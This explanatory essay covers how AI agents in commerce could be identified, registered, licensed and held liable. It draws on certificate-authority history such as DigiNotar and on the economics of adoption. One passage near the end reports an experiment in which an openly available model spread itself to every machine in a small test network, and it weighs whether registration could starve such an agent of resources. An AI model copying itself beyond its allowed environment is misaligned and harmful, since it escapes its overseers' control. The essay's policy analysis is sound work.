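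One company could do most of these jobs for everyone who trades on its platform. It can pay for screening, monitoring and refunds out of the fees it charges sellers. It can remove a fraudster within minutes, and its terms of service may let it exclude almost anyone, including a seller that competes with it. Unless a law or contract provides for an outside arbitrator, a seller can appeal only to the company that removed it.

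Sellers may also find it hard to leave. Suppose the bracket supplier earns 30,000 euros a year from 200,000 euros of sales on one platform and can't take its ratings elsewhere. If the platform raises its fee by five percentage points, the supplier loses 10,000 euros a year. Leaving would cost it 30,000 euros a year until it found new customers, so it will probably accept the higher fee.

The companies in a consortium write the rules they use, and they support it with membership dues and their engineers' time. Anthropic gave MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025. That foundation is part of the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects. Google gave A2A to the Linux Foundation in June 2025. Anyone can use an open protocol without permission, so a consortium can do little about fraudsters beyond withholding membership or a certification mark. A company that dislikes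 a technical decision can argue its case within the consortium or build its own version.

Private rules can work well. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) points out that merchants used shared records and exclusive clubs to support trade before the modern regulatory state existed. But members of such groups agree most easily on rules that require little of them, which may be one reason MCP and A2A make so many security features optional. Members can also fail to agree. If Microsoft, Amazon and Google adopt different identity standards, or implement the same one differently, companies that use their tools will struggle to share a marketplace. Reid and colleagues find that no institution is clearly responsible for connecting these systems.

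A government can go further and make registration a condition of doing business. Taxpayers or applicants pay for the register, and the law can shut an agent out of a whole market, though only within that government's borders. An operator that objects can usually go to a tribunal or court, which is more independent than a platform's complaints department but slower. A register can fail because its entries are out of date, because officials approve applications without checking them, or because a government uses it against critics.

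A licence demands more than registration because the applicant has to pass a test. *An Economy of AI Agents* suggests that agents working in law, finance or critical infrastructure may need something like the occupational licences people hold. Requiring a licence for every purchasing agent would be much harder to justify, since the buyer's spending limits already contain most of the harm.

Blycha and colleagues would let a government either run the register itself or accredit an independent operator. They want the operator to be independent of every AI company and to answer to a court or regulator. However, the design they promote relies on protocols from a company called Nooriam, which would at first also control the specifications, testing and certification. A private company can therefore have considerable power over a register even if the register is legally public.

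### How browsers policed the web's certificate authorities

The web's certificate authorities operate under a mixture of these models. Private companies issue the certificates, a consortium of issuers and browser makers writes common rules, and each browser maker decides which issuers its software will trust. After a breach at the Dutch authority DigiNotar in 2011, the major browser makers stopped trusting its certificates, and the company went bankrupt that September.

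An intruder got into DigiNotar's network in June and on 10 July issued a false certificate that covered Google's websites. DigiNotar discovered the break-in on 19 July and revoked the false certificates it found, but it missed the Google one and didn't tell the public. In August, someone with access to internet traffic in Iran used the certificate to impersonate Google, which made it possible to read people's email. Most browsers showed no warning because they trusted DigiNotar.

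Google's browser, Chrome, contained a list of the authorities that really issued Google's certificates, so it rejected the false one. In late August, an Iranian user asked about the warning on a Google help forum. By then the certificate had been usable for about seven weeks. Fox-IT, a security company that investigated the breach, counted at least 531 false certificates. It found that about 300,000 internet addresses, almost all in Iran, had encountered the false Google certificate.

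Google, Mozilla and Microsoft soon removed DigiNotar from their lists of trusted authorities. DigiNotar also issued certificates for Dutch government services, and some browser makers initially continued to trust those. After investigators could not rule out that the intruder had also reached that part of the system, the government took over DigiNotar's operations and the browser makers stopped trusting the remaining certificates. Microsoft delayed its update in the Netherlands to give public bodies time to replace their certificates. No court had ordered browsers to reject DigiNotar, which went bankrupt on 20 September.

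DigiNotar had passed its audits, yet Fox-IT found outdated software and a single weak password that gave access to all the certificate servers. Google had never been a DigiNotar customer but was still exposed, because any authority on a browser's list could vouch for almost any website. If 100 authorities each have a 0.5% chance of a serious breach in a given year, there is a 39% chance that at least one will have a breach that exposes almost every website.

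Engineers at Google responded with Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs whose specification the IETF published in 2013. It works like this:

1. Before issuing a certificate, the authority sends it to several logs. Each returns a signed promise to publish it.
2. The authority attaches these promises to the certificate.
3. The browser rejects a certificate that lacks enough of them.
4. The owner of a website, or a service acting for the owner, reads the logs and looks for certificates that the owner never requested.

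Each log combines the fingerprints of its entries in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until one fingerprint represents the whole log. Removing or altering an old entry changes that final fingerprint. Proving that one certificate is among a billion takes only about 30 fingerprints, because 2³⁰ is slightly more than a billion.

The logs make false certificates hard to hide, though they don't prevent them. In 2015 they helped reveal that Symantec, one of the largest authorities, had issued certificates for Google's domains without permission. After further problems emerged, browser makers withdrew their trust in Symantec in stages, because cutting it off at once would have broken a large share of the web's secure sites. Chrome finished the process in 2018.

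### What carries over to agents

Browser makers could discipline certificate authorities because a few companies control the browsers most people use, and the authorities don't pay them for approval. TRUSTe, by contrast, depended on fees from the websites it was supposed to police. Agents have no close equivalent to the browser makers. The decision to trust a credential may lie with the company that built the agent, a gateway, a payment network or someone running open-source software at home. If each business chooses its own issuers, a careless issuer loses customers one at a time and may survive for years. Payment networks come closest to the browser makers' power because they can stop many agents from making payments.

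Agents' software could avoid one of the web's mistakes by limiting what each issuer may vouch for. The purchasing agent might accept a Dutch business register's credentials only for Dutch companies. An attacker who breached the register then could not use it to impersonate a Spanish supplier.

Public logs would let the bracket supplier discover that someone had obtained a credential in its name. They would work best for the long-lived credentials that identify companies. If the supplier ran 50 agents and renewed each one's credential every hour, logging those credentials would add 438,000 entries a year, and competitors could see how busy it was. A small supplier is unlikely to read the logs, so its bank or marketplace would have to check them.

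The Dutch government's experience shows the risk of depending on a single issuer. When an issuer fails, honest companies need time to switch to another, but every day of delay helps the intruder. A company that already holds a credential from a second issuer can switch immediately. Until the others have switched, buyers could keep accepting the failed issuer's credentials for price enquiries only.

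### Which rules are binding

Few of the rules that would protect the purchasing agent are legally binding. *AI Identity* reviewed five jurisdictions and found fragmented regulation, with no federal law on AI identity in the United States. The table combines some of the measures listed in that paper with the technical and private rules described above.

| Rule | Is it binding? | What it means for the bracket purchase |
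|---|---|---|
| Disclosure duty in the EU AI Act | Yes, since August 2026 | People must learn that they are dealing with AI unless it is obvious, but one agent need not identify itself to another |
| China's labelling rules | Yes, since September 2025 | They cover AI-generated content, not authority to sell brackets |
| Japan's AI Promotion Act | It is a law but imposes no binding duties | It gives the buyer nothing to enforce |
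| Singapore's framework for agentic AI | No | It offers guidance to the companies running the agents |
| NIST's tenets for agent identity | No | They could guide the design of both companies' systems |
| MCP and A2A | Only if a contract or platform requires them | They make a connection possible |
| A marketplace's terms | Yes, for its members | They can require a deposit and provide a way to settle disputes |

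Voluntary standards can acquire legal force if a marketplace writes them into its contracts or a court uses them to judge whether a company took reasonable care. In February 2026, a centre within NIST started an AI Agent Standards Initiative, which could supply such standards. California's AB 1405 provides for a public registry of auditors of AI systems. A listing would help a buyer identify an auditor, but it wouldn't show that the auditor's tests were any good.

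The EU also has a database in which providers must register certain high-risk AI systems, although it has postponed its duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 at the earliest. Blycha and colleagues note that the database records a system and its provider but doesn't control what the system does while running. They think most agents probably fall outside the database.

States can sue AI companies under existing law after harm occurs. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over alleged cyberattacks involving its agents and models, including the one on Hugging Face. According to Blycha and colleagues, the state alleges that OpenAI developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about safety. The case may clarify what duties a developer has to outsiders, but it is less likely to settle who pays when two small companies' agents disagree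 about an order.

### Registering agents by law

Proposals to identify agents began with a need for information about them. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) suggested identifiers that could link an action to an agent and its user, developer and deployer. Governments could use statistics from these identifiers to see how often agents operate in high-risk settings. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) argued that regulators and developers should prioritize this visibility, because without it policymakers have no assurance that agents are operating safely.

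A law requiring AI agents to be registered could make someone responsible for what they do. Companies, cars and ships already have to be registered before they can trade, use public roads or make international voyages. *An Economy of AI Agents* considers a similar rule, under which every agent that enters into a contract would need a registered person or company to answer for everything the agent does.

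The paper also explains why this is difficult. Few legal systems hold people liable for events they could neither foresee nor prevent. The law of agency usually limits a principal's responsibility to what the agent had actual or apparent authority to do. That works if the furniture maker tells its agent to buy 4,000 brackets for at most 6,000 euros, but much less well if someone tells an agent to "go make $1 million", because almost anything could fall within that instruction. Legislators would probably have to write new liability rules as well as create a register.

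The law could instead make an artificial entity responsible, as it does with companies. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes an "A-corp", which could own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. A public registry would record its human owner and the public keys that control it. The A-corp's main agent could give other agents limited permissions, which counterparties could check in well under a second. The A-corp would be responsible for whatever any copy of a model did under its identity, so nobody would have to decide whether 17 copies are one agent or 17.

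Owners would normally lose no more than they had put into the A-corp. The paper's reasons are that limited liability encourages people to register, and that punishing an owner who couldn't have prevented the harm does little to deter it. Courts could still hold owners personally liable in some cases, for example if they abused the A-corp to escape their debts. The paper allows for stricter liability if this proves inadequate.

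Limited liability could attract fraudsters. Suppose an A-corp with 1,000 euros takes a 3,000-euro deposit from each of ten buyers and moves the money abroad. It owes them 30,000 euros and has 1,000 left, so each buyer recovers 100. The registry may help the police find the owner, but only if the registered name is genuine. A compulsory bond or insurance policy would protect buyers better. Kevin Werbach's tiered proposal, which Blycha and colleagues describe, includes a bond. Basic registration would give an agent an identifier. The standard tier would record what the agent does and who is responsible for it, and would offer legal protection as an incentive. Full registration would add the bond and a procedure for settling disputes.

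An unregistered agent that copies itself is the hardest case. Blycha and colleagues cite a simplified experiment in which Anthropic's researchers made breaking into each machine trivial. An openly available model spread to all eight machines of a small network in four out of five trials. Registration wouldn't have prevented this. Blycha and colleagues argue that registration could still deprive such an agent of resources, because companies that deal only with registered agents would refuse to sell it computing power. *How to Count AIs* makes a similar argument. But the agent needs only one seller that doesn't check, or one stolen credential, so registration would slow it only if nearly every seller took part.

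### Why nobody wants to go first

A new identity system has little value until other people ask for it. Economists call this a network effect, and it can keep a useful system from spreading.

Suppose each supplier earns 4,000 euros a year from orders that agents place, and an ID costs it 600 euros a year. Without an ID, it loses the orders of buyers who insist on one. The ID is therefore worth buying only if those buyers account for more than 600 / 4,000 = 15% of orders.

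Buyers have a similar problem. Insisting on IDs saves each of them 600 euros a year in fraud, but it also means turning away suppliers that have none. If no supplier had an ID, turning them all away would cost the buyer 2,000 euros. If a share s of suppliers have one, the cost is 2,000 × (1 − s), so insisting makes sense when

2,000 × (1 − s) < 600,

which means that more than 70% of suppliers must already have an ID.

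At the start, no supplier has an ID and no buyer asks for one, so nobody gains by going first. But if every supplier had an ID and every buyer required one, nobody would gain by stopping. A marketplace with 20% of orders could move everyone from the first situation to the second, but one with 10% could not. If all the suppliers sold on the larger marketplace and it required IDs, each supplier would get one, and other buyers could then require IDs without losing any suppliers.

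Lowering the price makes the change much easier. If an ID cost 100 euros, buyers with slightly over 2.5% of orders would be enough to bring it about. Reid and colleagues credit this kind of approach with making web encryption nearly universal, since the nonprofit Let's Encrypt issues certificates free and automatically. They find no such service for agents, and no party with both the standing and the funding to create one.

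Adoption could also begin with uses that don't require anyone else to take part. Giving each agent a separate identity already helps a company keep track of its own agents, and the company can then show those identities to outsiders with little extra effort.

### What each way out would cost

**Large platforms** could require IDs soonest, and card networks have already begun to recognise registered agents. But that could let a few companies decide whose agents can trade. *AI Identity* lists the risk of a "two-tiered web" among the main limitations of the OpenID Foundation's 2025 proposals for agents. Small, honest operators would probably end up in the lower tier. A platform could reduce this risk by publishing its criteria, accepting several issuers, explaining each refusal and letting someone independent hear appeals. It has little commercial reason to do so unless customers or regulators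 insist.

Insurers have a more direct interest in preventing fraud. If the furniture maker is insured against fraud by suppliers, it gains little by asking for IDs, because the insurer pays for the losses. The insurer can restore the incentive with a discount. If IDs reduce expected claims from 900 to 400 euros a year, a discount of up to 500 euros leaves the insurer no worse off. But it needs good data to estimate these claims. Reid and colleagues find that data on agents' failures remain scarce, partly because companies discover most failures internally and worry about their reputations.

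Governments could require IDs from their own suppliers without regulating anyone else. Public purchasing accounts for roughly an eighth of economic output in OECD countries. In the example above, a buyer of that size would make an ID worth 500 euros a year to the average supplier, which would justify a cost of 400 euros but not 600. A complicated requirement would favour large contractors that already have staff to deal with it, so governments might have to offer the ID free to small firms.

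The law could also make companies liable for losses when their agents act without an ID. This would reach operators that ignore discounts and don't sell to governments, though fraudsters with no assets would still have little to lose. Blycha and colleagues warn that strict liability could discourage companies from using agents at all if they have no practical way to manage or insure the risk. Applying the liability to large payments first would give insurers time to learn what it costs.

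Any of these routes could create a new means of surveillance. Fox-IT could estimate how many people the false Google certificate affected because their browsers had checked its validity with DigiNotar's server, which recorded the requests. If agents check a registry every time they meet, its operator could likewise learn who deals with whom, even without seeing their messages. Blycha and colleagues would keep the content of contracts and interactions out of the register, but there would still be a record of who made each request. Buyers could instead download a complete list of revoked credentials every hour and check it on their own machines. The registry's operator would then learn much less, but a credential could remain usable for up to an hour after someone revoked it.

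Separate national systems could leave the furniture maker with its original problem, because a supplier in Singapore would still need a way to prove its agent's authority to a buyer in Germany. Blycha and colleagues found that none of the digital identity laws they reviewed covers agents yet. Australia's Digital ID Act covers the verification of individuals, while Singapore's Corppass serves businesses. The EU's planned digital wallet comes closer to what agents need because it is open to both people and companies and can hold proof that someone is authorized to act for another.

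If 30 countries negotiated in pairs to recognize each other's registers, they would need 435 agreements. One common agreement would be simpler, but a fraudster could then register in the country with the weakest checks and use the resulting credential in the other 29. The agreement should therefore let buyers reject one country's register without leaving the whole system, as browsers did when they rejected the certificate authority DigiNotar.
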